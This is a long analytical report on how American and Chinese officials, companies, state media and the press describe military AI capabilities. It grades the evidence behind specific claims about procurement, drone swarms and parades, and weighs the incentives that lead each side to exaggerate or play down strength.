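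AI companies are in a more awkward position because a rival may be using their products. *Russia is weaponizing US-built AI to make killer drones* (Tucker, September 2026) reported that AI companies were raising alarms and that the Trump administration was not acting on them. A company that reports misuse of its models admits that its safeguards failed, which makes the warning more believable than a sales pitch, but the warning also advertises the models as good enough for war. The phrase "to make killer drones" could mean anything from help with a parts list to software that picks targets, which are very different claims about Russia. Companies that want to keep selling to a rival country gain instead by saying that its army would get little from their products.

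Campaigners for a pre-emptive ban need the weapon to seem close enough to frighten people, but not so close that armies already depend on it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organizations launched in 2013, has had trouble presenting it this way. *The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and its media problems* (Tschersich, 2018), a bachelor's thesis on 111 newspaper articles about the campaign, found the coalition's message about whether such weapons exist "ambiguous and paradoxical".

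Solovyeva and Hynek argue in *When stigmatization does not work* (2023) that the campaign against autonomous weapons has been hurt by its own imagery. Campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers each won a treaty in much less than a decade by strongly stigmatizing the weapon. Autonomous weapons are harder to define, and they think campaigners got round this by using pictures from science fiction, which distorted the public's idea of the weapons and made the call for a ban easier to dismiss. Solovyeva and Hynek do not oppose a ban. Their main evidence is that ten years of campaigning had produced no treaty, but this has other possible explanations, including the CCW's consensus rule and several large armies' wish to keep the weapons.

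Such imagery can also play down what already exists. Bode and Huelss, two scholars of international relations, argue that images of humanoid robots that may never be built draw attention away from the automated features that armies have gradually added to weapons. People who expect military AI to look like the Terminator may not find a loitering munition remarkable.

### Why states misdescribe their own strength

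Much of what one government says about a rival starts with what the rival says about itself. A government knows its own weapons best, but Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, explained why its rivals could not simply ask about them and rely on the answer.

His argument starts from the fact that war is wasteful. Suppose two states can agree on how to split $100 or fight over it, at a cost of $20 each and with even odds. Each can expect $30 on average from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain it would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split can satisfy both. They could resolve their disagreement about who would win by sharing what they know about their forces, and so avoid a war that both would regret.

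According to Fearon, states don't simply tell each other how strong they are, because each wants a good deal. A state may exaggerate its strength to deter an attack or win concessions, or hide it if disclosure would expose a weakness or spoil a surprise attack. If a rival moderated its demands whenever a state claimed to be strong, weak states would make the claim too, and the rival would learn nothing from it.

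Governments may also discount a rival's true statements. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate Austrian military action against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect on German leaders. Hiding strength can mislead a rival just as much. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his chances at fifty-fifty if he attacked at once. Japan could hardly have corrected the Russians without giving up the surprise.

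A state's claim about its strength is informative only if the state backs it with something a weaker state would be unwilling to do. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances and making promises that voters would punish a leader for breaking. Claims about military AI are especially hard to back up this way. Ordering ten thousand drones is expensive, so a rival can learn something from the order. Saying that the drones choose their own targets adds no expense, and outsiders can't see whether it is true. Claims about autonomy are therefore easier to fake than claims about numbers.

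Fearon allows that states that deal with each other repeatedly may build a reputation for honesty. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2004) found that talk alone can make an arms race unlikely if few governments would want new weapons whatever the other side does.

A state can also refuse to say whether it has a weapon. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a strong country deciding whether to attack a weak one that may have acquired an advanced weapon. Some strong countries will attack in any case and some never will. The outcome depends on a third group, opportunists, who attack if they know that the weak country is unarmed. If inspections reveal whether the weak country is armed, an unarmed country invites attack and so has a strong reason to arm. If the strong country can't tell, an unarmed country gets some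 of the weapon's protection without acquiring it. Uncertainty can then leave both countries better off, because fewer weak countries arm.

Silence can protect an unarmed country only if armed countries sometimes stay silent too, because otherwise silence would reveal that a country is unarmed. Armed countries may have good reason to stay silent. In the model, a strong country can take an open display as a sign of a reckless leader who might share the weapon with terrorists, and attack. But uncertainty also leads some opportunists to guess wrong and attack a country that is armed. Baliga and Sjöström's examples of ambiguity are Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, and Saddam Hussein's Iraq.

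A country whose drones still need pilots could also keep its rivals guessing about what they can do. It would probably gain less than a country suspected of having nuclear weapons, since a somewhat smarter drone can't deter an invasion the way one hidden nuclear weapon can. Baliga and Sjöström also leave out prestige, and they note that ambiguity fails if a state gains too much from showing off its weapons, which a country that exports drones has strong reasons to do.

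A government that really has a secret capability must choose when to reveal it. Most weapons still work after an enemy learns about them, but some do not. In the 1960s the United States could track Soviet missile submarines, and it kept this secret until a spy ring told Moscow. The Americans then took years to recover part of the ability. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) uses this contest to test the view that states are more likely to reveal a capability when they could replace it and when they doubt that the rival can counter it. One long case is a modest test, but it shows that both conditions can matter.

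Target-recognition software is hard to place in this scheme. An enemy who knew which shapes or heat patterns it looks for might fool it with cheap disguises, so a government has reason to keep them secret. But disclosure is less worrying if engineers could then retrain the software, because the loss might not last. Governments can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s, Green and Long write, the United States let the Soviets see that its stealth aircraft were effective while apparently feeding them false information about the technology. A careful government would therefore release a film of a drone hitting its target without showing how the drone found it, but so would a government hiding the fact that a person was piloting the drone.

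A government may even want to alarm its rival. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken describes states revealing a weapon so that competitors spend money on defences against something they only partly understand. In an article for War on the Rocks, he cites the unveiling of the American F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft as successful examples. Analysts in the target country who then raise the alarm may be doing what the rival hoped, even if they are honest.

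Keeping a weapon secret can also make it less effective. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, points out that troops who never practise with a hidden weapon under realistic conditions may use it badly or find that it does not work.

### One statement, several audiences

A government cannot choose who hears a public statement. Suppose a minister tells parliament that a rival's drone swarms could overwhelm the army's air defences. Voters may accept a larger defence budget, but allies who depend on that army may start to doubt it. The rival also learns that the government fears its swarms, and perhaps that someone has been watching its tests. If the minister calls the swarms a bluff, the allies relax, but the budget becomes harder to defend and the rival has a reason to prove him wrong.

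The minister could tell each audience something different in private. But a private warning to a rival carries little risk for the minister, so by Fearon's reasoning it persuades less. Leaders often speak in public so that voters hear the statement and could punish them for backing down.

Hummel (2015), in *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, analyses a country with two enemies. One would attack if the country were weak, and the other would strike first if the country were becoming strong. Any clear disclosure could provoke one of them, so under some conditions the country does best by staying vague. How well this works depends partly on the quality of the enemies' own intelligence.

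Audiences also judge weapons by appearance. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak, who observed that Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck, while American ships hid better missiles inside the hull. The Soviet ships looked invincible but would probably have lost in battle. Luttwak called advanced weapons "black boxes" in peacetime, because even specialists cannot tell from outside how well they work.

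### How the defence press passes claims on

Most people in all these audiences hear about a rival's weapons from journalists, who can rarely inspect the weapons and so depend on officials, companies and the footage that both provide. For *Contending Frames* (2021), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues searched 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. Of the organizations mentioned in articles about killer robots, about 32 percent were AI companies, 25 percent were parts of the US government and less than 1 percent were foreign governments. Readers of these articles would seldom have seen a rival's own account, though it might have been no more reliable.

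The press also relies on a few experts. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites a finding that the ten most cited AI scholars take up 70 percent of the media space in the United States and Britain. That figure is for AI news in general, and there are even fewer weapons specialists.

At an arms fair, the maker supplies the brochure, the film and the person to interview, and a reporter with a deadline has little else to go on. Companies can also bypass reporters by issuing press releases. In Imbrie and colleagues' study, PR Newswire, which distributes these releases, used the four story types they searched for more often than any other source. Of its 671 uses, 380 described AI as a competition and only 27 were about killer robots. Some of the 380 were surely about business rivalry rather than war, because the search caught any mention of AI close to words such as "battle"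 or "rivalry". The New York Times used the killer robots story most often, 121 times.

Arms makers' claims can spread beyond the trade press into academic writing. Bode and Huelss, for example, cite media reports on the machine-learning weapons of the Russian arms maker Kalashnikov. A later author could then cite Bode and Huelss as an academic source for a company's announcement.

Translation can unintentionally exaggerate a claim. The Chinese word *zizhu* can mean "autonomous" or "independent", and Chinese firms use it for equipment designed without foreign help, so a hurried translator can mistakenly describe a drone designed in China as autonomous. Words for "unmanned" carry a similar risk.

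Other outlets then copy the story, and each copy looks like a confirmation. Secretary of Defense Rock complained that nearly every major American outlet had published a long article on the "drone and AI revolution" within a year, all telling much the same story. Ten reports based on one press release are still one source, and readers had reason to keep this in mind when they saw the coverage of a Turkish drone in Libya. A headline writer may also cut the original's qualifications, and an editor may add a picture. In *Visuals of AI in the military domain*, Nadibaidze (2024) asks editors to find alternatives to the humanoid robots that commonly illustrate the subject.

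Journalists can understate as well. In wartime they often rely on their own side's officials and repeat their reassurances as readily as their warnings. The Al Jazeera Journalism Review's *Anthropomorphising AI in War* (2026) argues that North American reporters covering American and Israeli operations describe software in human terms and borrow the industry's jargon, which hides the human cost and the responsibility of the people who build and use it. Another article in the Review found that parts of the Western press echoed American and Israeli leaders' language about the 2026 attack on Iran.

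Only two content studies deal directly with how the press covers autonomous weapons, one by Imbrie and colleagues and the other a thesis by Tschersich, and neither tests whether the articles were accurate. Imbrie and colleagues found that killer robots became a smaller part of AI news. The theme was almost as common as competition in 2015, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was courting the press, but by 2020 it had 96 uses and competition had 728. Their data cover only American sources and end before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. No published study appears to have compared a sample of press reports about particular weapons with what tests, wreckage or operators later showed.

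## How does the United States describe Chinese military AI?

American officials and technology executives have warned since 2017 that China could overtake the United States in military AI. They have usually been asking for something too, such as a bigger Pentagon budget, closer work between the armed forces and technology companies, or lighter regulation. Public evidence shows that the PLA wants AI for a wide range of military tasks and is paying for many experiments, but it seldom shows whether the results work. Since late 2025 the American government has spoken about China more softly, so its statements now need checking for understatement as well as exaggeration.

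### The warnings and what they asked for

In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Most of the plan concerns the civilian economy, but it also calls for AI to support military command, war-gaming and defence equipment. The consultancy Booz Allen and CSIS responded with a sponsored article in The Atlantic that described a technological contest at least as important as the space race. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an investigation by the AI policy publication Transformer, traces the American fear of losing such a race to this period. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told senators at a hearing about a privacy scandal at his company that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

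The plan was good evidence of ambition, but some people claimed much more. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build AI that matches people at most tasks. He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the story was only a sales pitch.

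Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. In its 2021 final report, the commission wrote that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans" and that China could overtake the United States within a decade if trends did not change. It asked for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Several commissioners' employers could expect to gain from some of these proposals. But the forecast was conditional and the commission gave its reasons, so it is better described as a worst-case warning than as threat inflation. Later that year, the study of 343 PLA contracts by Georgetown University's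 Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found that the PLA was buying AI.

Nicolas Chaillan, the US Air Force's first chief software officer, resigned in frustration at the pace of change. In October 2021 he told the Financial Times that the United States had no fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years and that the contest was already "a done deal". He blamed slow bureaucracy, Google's reluctance to work with the Pentagon on AI, and weak cyber defences in some government departments, which he compared to a kindergarten's.

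His job gave him good evidence of American failings but no special insight into the PLA, which has a large bureaucracy of its own. He also offered no measure for judging whether the contest was over. In 2023 he founded Ask Sage, a company that sells AI tools to government agencies, but that was two years after the interview and does not show that he was insincere.

In July 2023 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. His company prepares data for training AI and had won a $249 million Pentagon deal the year before. The ratio depends heavily on whose money counts:

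- Private investors put about $67 billion into American AI companies in 2023 and about $8 billion into Chinese ones, according to Stanford University's AI Index. If private money counts, the United States was spending several times more than China.
- CSET's study of the 343 contracts estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, roughly as much as the Pentagon. If only military money counts, the two were about level.
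- Chinese state bodies and state-backed funds also invest in AI for factories, cities and policing. A count of all government money might produce a ratio of three, but much of that money would have little to do with weapons.

Even a correct ratio would be evidence only of purchases, at stage two.

### The Pentagon's report of December 2025

By law, the Pentagon must report to Congress on the PLA every year. The summary of *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) warns that China's buildup has made the American homeland increasingly vulnerable, and lists AI among the military technologies that China is developing ever faster. The report's detailed pages on AI are much more restrained. At the Zhuhai airshow in November 2024, Chinese exhibitors displayed truck-mounted drone launchers, modules for releasing swarms from aircraft, and a model of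 a two-seat fighter that could command drones. According to the report, the AI features advertised with these systems were either hopes for the future or modest present abilities. Unmanned systems marketed as using AI generally still needed people to enter fixed targets beforehand, fly them remotely or give them extensive instructions.

The analysts also credited China with real progress. They wrote that Chinese companies were delivering AI to the PLA, that the gap between Chinese and American language models had narrowed in 2024, and that hackers linked to the Chinese state had used AI to study networks and refine their commands. Microsoft and OpenAI had reported similar hacking in February 2024. But Chinese AI developers were short of advanced chips and were stockpiling them. Huawei had used shell companies to obtain about two million processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

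Diplomacy may have influenced the report. President Trump had accepted an invitation to Beijing the month before, and the preface calls relations with China stronger than they had been in many years. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) noted that the report departed from recent editions' emphasis on the looming challenge of China's buildup. But the restraint on AI was probably not meant to please Beijing. The same analysts wrote severely about Chinese missiles, nuclear weapons and hacking, and their view of autonomy matches what Stokes told a congressional commission in early 2024, under a different president. The report's age is a bigger weakness, since it mostly describes 2024.

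Few news readers would have learned of these doubts. Noury (2025), in *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*, accurately covered the warheads, aircraft carriers and defence budget for Defense News but did not mention AI. The most reassuring findings on AI were on page 57 of the DOD report.

### A warning by way of Moscow

In August 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, spoke about AI at an event in Washington held by the news site Breitbart. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported his remarks under the headline *Китай может обойти США в технологической гонке по ИИ, заявили в Пентагоне* (2026), or "China may overtake the US in the AI technology race, the Pentagon says". The article quotes Michael as saying that the United States would endanger its military and economic superiority if it did not lead in AI,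 but the quoted remarks do not mention China. An AI-written summary above the article also attributes the headline's claim to him.

Michael's quoted sentence gives a reason to invest, not an estimate of Chinese strength. He may well believe that China could overtake the United States, and the agency paraphrased him as saying that the race could decide whether the American or the Chinese model of development prevails. Russian readers received the quoted sentence as an admission of weakness by the Pentagon, which a Russian state agency has an interest in publishing.

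The table grades each claim by the most advanced stage of evidence that public information supported when the speaker made it.

| Claim | What it helped to ask for | Stage of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| China means to lead the world in AI (reactions to the 2017 plan) | Government money, fewer limits on technology companies | 1: an authentic plan |
| China could overtake the United States within a decade (the commission, 2021) | Five times more Pentagon spending on AI, chip controls | 2: some known purchases |
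| The contest is already lost (Chaillan, 2021) | Faster Pentagon software work, more help from companies | 2 for Chinese purchases, none for the outcome |
| China spends three times more (Wang, 2023) | Faster military adoption of AI | 2, with an unclear basis for the figure |
| Chinese drones sold as using AI mostly still need operators (Pentagon, 2025) | Nothing specific, since the law requires the report | 3: prototypes on show |
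| Losing the lead in AI would endanger American superiority (Michael, 2026) | Faster American adoption of AI | None needed, since it describes no Chinese weapon |

### What the PLA is trying to buy

The PLA publishes many of its purchase requests so that companies can bid, including companies that have never worked for the armed forces. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024 in *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study. They found the requests in a larger set of documents with keyword searches and a language model, translated them with a language model, and then read a large subset themselves, checking the original Chinese.

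The study defines "AI-related" broadly, including data storage and virtual-reality equipment. It covers command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, but mostly leaves out robots and autonomous vehicles, which the researchers plan to cover separately. The study is therefore strong evidence about Chinese military AI in general but weak evidence about autonomous weapons.

Within those limits, the requests were specific. PLA buyers wanted software to recognise submarines from underwater sound, work out the orbits of satellites, see through camouflage and help missiles tell targets from background clutter. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, locating and tracking targets. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a library of faked images, video and audio, with source material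 in at least ten languages, and another was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. Buyers also asked for chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD.

Most requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues infer from this that the PLA was trying out many ideas cheaply and expected some to fail. They found no request for a major weapon system, and they could not tell whether any purchase had produced something that worked or that troops had adopted.

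The study may have counted too many requests or too few. The Chinese word for "target" can also mean an object that a sensor detects, and an "algorithm" for tracking satellites may be ordinary orbital mechanics. The researchers included doubtful cases, so some of the requests may have nothing to do with AI or attacks. But they had no classified documents, and the PLA probably keeps its most important programmes out of public tenders. The work will also be hard to repeat, because the requests are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually.

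The PLA's long list of requests may also reveal weaknesses, since people usually ask for what they lack. Probasco and colleagues point out that the PLA distrusts its own officers' judgment and hopes software will compensate. They also link the many requests about undersea detection to Chinese worries about American submarines, which are hard to find. An American official could cite the same documents to argue either that China is catching up underwater or that it is still far behind.

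### Equipment and the ability to use it

In *Peace Disease*, a CSIS study published in November 2026, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman argue that analysts of the PLA overwhelmingly focus on its strengths. The title is a Chinese expression for the softness of an army that has gone decades without a war. The researchers deliberately looked for the PLA's weaknesses and interviewed military operators from the United States, Australia, India, Japan, the Philippines and Taiwan who had dealt directly with Chinese forces.

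They found that China had improved in almost every area, but expected it to have serious problems in a major war. Political commissars share command with military officers, which could slow decisions. Purges have removed many senior commanders. Anti-submarine warfare remains a particular weakness. The PLA could also struggle to identify and attack targets it had not planned for, and its buyers were requesting AI for this kind of work.

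Jones and colleagues also write that corruption in the PLA and its suppliers could lead to defective weapons, false training certificates and falsified evaluation reports, a particular problem for AI. If suppliers fake the tests of a target-recognition program, China's own generals may not know how often it fails. An earlier CSET study, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, found that Chinese defence experts had also voiced doubts about the PLA's use of AI.

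Interviews with sailors and pilots are good evidence of how Chinese crews behave in peacetime, but they are less useful for judging software, which the PLA might not use until a war. Researchers who find weaknesses in the PLA do not always call for less spending. The CSIS researchers want the United States and its allies to build cheap underwater drones faster to exploit the PLA's trouble with submarines.

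Some analysts judge that the United States leads in military AI overall but that China may lead in drone swarms. They point to America's better chips, its lead in the strongest AI models and its experience using software such as Maven in real operations. China's possible lead in swarms comes mostly from its industry, which makes most of the world's small commercial drones and could build military ones in huge numbers. In August 2023 the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years, and said it would help overcome China's "biggest advantage, which is mass".

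A large number of drones does not by itself make a swarm. In staged demonstrations, the Pentagon released 103 small drones from fighter jets in 2016 and filmed them flying in formation, and a Chinese state company flew 119 together in 2017. The request for a system to control 80 aircraft shows that the PLA wanted more than it had, and the Pentagon judged the advanced swarming advertised at Zhuhai to be an aspiration. There is good evidence that China leads in the number of drones. It may also lead in swarms that can cooperate under jamming, but nobody has shown this in public.

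The best-supported American warnings are the specific ones that the PLA wants to use AI to find American submarines and track satellites, wants American chips, and is experimenting quickly. The evidence also supports the commission's general concern of 2021, since Chinese models have come closer to American ones. It does not support Chaillan's verdict or any claim that China already has better autonomous weapons, though it cannot rule out the latter.

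### How companies used the race

American companies have cited the race with China when seeking contracts. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, the software company that runs Maven, argued that either the United States or its adversaries would own AI. Palantir later won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the president that America "must win the AI war", with a link to a five-point plan. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, though such warnings may not have caused the increase.

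Others used China to argue against regulation. SB 1047, a bill California legislators considered in 2024, would have required companies to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that warned Californians the bill would let China take the lead, Transformer reported. A group funded by Meta later ran similar advertisements against AI regulation. In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the rivalry in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data, which have only a remote connection to Chinese military AI.

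Anthropic and Nvidia disagreed about whether restricting chip exports helps the United States stay ahead of China in AI, and each company's position suits its business. Anthropic called for tighter controls so that China could not build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, called the controls misguided and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in his 2025 essay *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that governments have agreed to give up safety rules in return for national security, and that this bargain rests on three false promises.

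Deregulating AI is supposed to bring a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater security. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months, so a country would be giving up its rules for an advantage that may last only months. Clear rules can also speed investment, because companies know what they will be liable for. On security, Abiri expects unregulated AI to help hostile states spread propaganda, to make biological weapons easier to build and eventually to produce systems that nobody can control.

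Abiri does not dispute that China is advancing quickly, and his argument depends on it. A reader can therefore believe the warnings about the PLA and still reject lighter regulation as the response. A supporter of deregulation would answer that even a few months' lead could matter in a war, and that a small gap makes delay riskier. The strength of that answer depends on how long a given rule would delay the armed forces, and a rule requiring a safety test before a public chatbot's release might not delay them at all.

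Many people who warn about the race sincerely believe in it, as Transformer concedes, and some have backed their warnings with money. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the survival of the free world was at stake in the contest with China. He then started an investment fund that bets mainly on energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. He would hardly have built the fund on a forecast he thought was nonsense, even if critics can call it profiting from fear. But his sincerity is not evidence that the forecast is right.

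Transformer is most convincing when it argues that China is not racing to build AGI. China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI, and the government has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, as a state crash programme would require. This does not answer the warnings about military AI, because a government with little interest in AGI can still want software that finds submarines. Transformer discloses that its main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has also funded CSET, a think tank that many advocates of the race cite.

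Michael Swaine's 2022 paper *Threat Inflation and the Chinese Military* argues that American officials and analysts often exaggerate the threat from the PLA by using evidence selectively and treating the worst case as the likely one. He wrote it for the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint. He granted that China's forces pose real challenges, especially in Asia, but thought that exaggeration wastes money and makes a crisis more likely. Although Swaine was writing about the Chinese military as a whole, his criticism fits Chaillan's remark and Wang's ratio well. It does not fit the Pentagon's pages on AI in 2025, because the Pentagon did not believe most of the advertisements it examined.

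### Claims that America is safely ahead

President Trump has said repeatedly that the United States is leading China in AI by a lot. American companies still have the strongest commercial models, which gives his claim some support, but the claim is weak evidence about armed forces. Probasco and colleagues warn that a lead in AI models does not mean that the American armed forces will use AI better than the PLA. An army can gain much from a merely adequate model if it connects the model to its sensors and trains its troops to use it.

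Sellers can also have a reason to play down a threat. In July 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNN that Americans need not worry about the Chinese military using American chips, because it could not rely on a supply that Washington might cut off. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips to China. Yet the purchase requests show that parts of the PLA sought Nvidia chips in 2023 and 2024. They do not show how many chips the PLA got or how much it depends on them. Huang may therefore have been right that Chinese commanders would rather use Chinese chips, but he was wrong to suggest that the question was settled.

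The Trump administration's National Defense Strategy of January 2026 ranked China as its second priority, after defence of the homeland. Army Times (2026) reported that Trump in his first term and Joe Biden after him had treated Beijing as the main adversary. Bloomberg Government's *US Defense Strategy Downplays Threat of Confrontation With China* (2026) also noted a softer tone. But the strategy did not play down China's capability, since it called for a realistic view of the speed, scale and quality of China's buildup.

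Tucker (2026), in *Pentagon update on National Defense Strategy cites progress, omits key threats*, reported that the Pentagon's September 2026 update to Congress listed accomplishments but masked depleted arsenals, strategic distractions and a quiet retreat from the defence of Europe. All three are American problems, and none concerns Chinese AI. The update is therefore an example of a government making its own side look stronger, which can mislead the public about the balance as much as a low estimate of the enemy. A month earlier, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) had concluded that the American arsenal could no longer deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. It called for the United States to mass-produce cheap, precise weapons, so its conclusion also supported a request.

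Members of Congress have also had trouble getting information. In September 2026, senators of both parties accused a Pentagon leader of being frustratingly opaque about military priorities (PBS News, *Bipartisan criticism from senators about Pentagon briefing on U.S. defense strategy*, 2026). In August, the Pentagon had stopped publishing its independent weapons testing office's reports (Terrill, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). Officials said cuts to the office would save money, while critics warned they could lead to costly mistakes. The reports had given the public stage-four evidence about American weapons, which China does not provide about its own. Without them, outsiders will find it harder to check whether the United States is ahead, as its president maintains, or falling behind, as its contractors warn.

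## How does China describe American military AI and its own?

The Communist Party oversees China's diplomats, state media and military researchers, but they describe military AI very differently. Diplomats and defence ministry spokespeople call American military AI reckless and say that weapons must stay under human control. State media show off drones, robots and swarms, sometimes making claims that go well beyond the evidence. Military researchers, writing in Chinese for other specialists, often worry that the PLA lags behind the United States.

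### The spokespeople

The Pentagon's December 2025 report doubted much of what Chinese exhibitors claimed for their AI, but Beijing still attacked it. On 25 December the defence ministry spokesman Zhang Xiaogang accused Washington of hyping a "China military threat" to mislead the world and said China's policy is defensive, according to the state news agency Xinhua's *Defense ministry denounces US report hyping 'China military threat'* (2025). The same day a foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said the Pentagon was distorting China's policies to justify US military hegemony (Xinhua's *China opposes US report driving a wedge between China and other countries*, 2025).

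Zhang had a point about some American claims, such as Chaillan's remark that the contest was already "a done deal". But in Xinhua's account he did not dispute any particular finding of the report. He could have quoted the Pentagon's doubts about Chinese drones, which were good evidence against alarm, but that would have embarrassed the Chinese companies that had advertised the drones.

In March 2026, reporters asked China's foreign ministry about Pentagon talks with AI companies on using AI tools to look for weaknesses in China's power grids and other networks. A person familiar with the Pentagon's thinking had described the plan as a response to China's own lack of guardrails. Mao Ning, a ministry spokesperson, told the reporters that the United States had long been the leading source of instability in cyberspace, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the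 U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026).

On 11 March, Jiang Bin of China's defence ministry answered a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of companies' AI and had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran. He warned against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death", according to Xinhua's *'Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications'* (2026). In the fuller text on Tencent News, a Chinese news site, he added that the disaster in the film *The Terminator* could come true.

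American forces have used targeting software such as Maven in real operations, so evidence of combat use, at stage six, supports part of Jiang's complaint. His suggestion that algorithms decide whom to kill needs proof at stage seven, and he gave none. An academic quoted in Fudan Development Institute's *AI risks come to fore amid standoff with Anthropic* argued more carefully that even powerful AI models cannot guarantee reliability on a real battlefield, and that the Pentagon's push could fuel an arms race. Neither point depends on any American weapon having chosen its own target.

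Jiang also said that "all relevant weapon systems" must be under human control, but he did not say which systems were relevant or how much control was enough. At the talks in Geneva, China has proposed a definition of autonomous weapons so narrow that it might exclude a drone able to pick its own targets. Jiang's statement is good evidence of the position China wants foreigners to hear, but readers can learn little from it about how PLA weapons work.

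### Parades and swarms

State media have made bolder claims. On 3 September 2025 China held a military parade in Beijing to mark the 80th anniversary of the end of the Second World War. In *China's New Sword*, an article for the state broadcaster's international channel, CGTN, Peng (2025) wrote that soldiers might no longer be needed on the front lines, and that the unmanned ground vehicles on show could be remotely controlled or "operate autonomously" and work in coordinated groups. Most of the people Peng quoted were officers from the parade units, and Peng acknowledged that the organisers had provided almost no details about the weapons.

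Before the parade, a PLA general, Wu Zeke, told reporters that every weapon in it would be Chinese-made and in active service. He was claiming that the weapons had been delivered to units, which is stage five. Viewers saw vehicles driving past, which proves only that the vehicles existed, which is stage three. CSIS's *China's Military Display and Its Indo-Pacific Message* notes that parades do not measure how well an army fights.

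Aita (2025), who studies the PLA at the Japanese defence ministry's research institute, gave the general's statement much more weight in *The Rapid Evolution of China's Air Power*. He thought it highly likely that a new stealth drone was already entering mass production, because Wu had said that all the equipment was in service and the drone's maker had shown earlier versions since 2021. Many Western analysts had expected large-scale deployment of the earlier type no sooner than 2029. Aita noted that his conclusion depended on accepting the official explanations as true.

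Aita also suggested that China was nearing deployment faster than the United States, whose comparable YFQ-42 had first flown a week before the parade. The comparison is weak because a truck towed the Chinese drone past the stands, which doesn't show how close it was to deployment, though Aita may still be right.

The best-known recent claim about a Chinese drone swarm came on 20 January 2026, when state broadcaster CCTV showed a test by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and said one soldier could control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched from several vehicles. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), the most detailed account, relays a report in the South China Morning Post. It says the drones had trained in simulators and real flights, and that some would scout, others would jam or act as decoys, and the rest would attack. Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university,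 said each drone carried an algorithm and that together they divided up the tasks through "autonomous negotiation". He said the university had also tested software that let drones plan their own routes and keep searching when their signals were jammed.

Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) describe the same broadcast in *PLA Watch*, an Asia Society newsletter. Their account helps confirm what CCTV claimed, but it can't confirm that the swarm worked, because it also relies on CCTV.

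On this evidence, the claim reaches stage three and meets some of the requirements for stage four. The university tested the software against jamming, but the published accounts do not report how strong the jamming was, how many drones took part in that test, how many attempts failed or whether anyone tried to shoot the drones down. They also say that one person "can" control 200 drones, not that one person did so in the flights shown. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, inferred that the demonstration almost certainly took place in controlled conditions, with clear skies and coordinates mapped beforehand. This is a reasonable inference about a broadcast meant to impress.

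Another state company, the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), had already launched 200 fixed-wing drones at once several years earlier, according to Yicai Global's *CETC Breaks Record for Biggest Fixed-Wing Drone Swarm*. The new claims were that one person could operate the swarm, that the drones divided the work among themselves, and that they could keep working under jamming. These abilities are harder to film than a mass launch, but they matter more in a war.

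The broadcast was also more than propaganda. The PLA's purchase requests had included a system for controlling large swarms, so the university was working on something the armed forces wanted. Morris and colleagues report that drone warfare is now part of the PLA's annual training, which is evidence that units practise with drones, though not that they have this swarm. The programme may be further along than CCTV showed.

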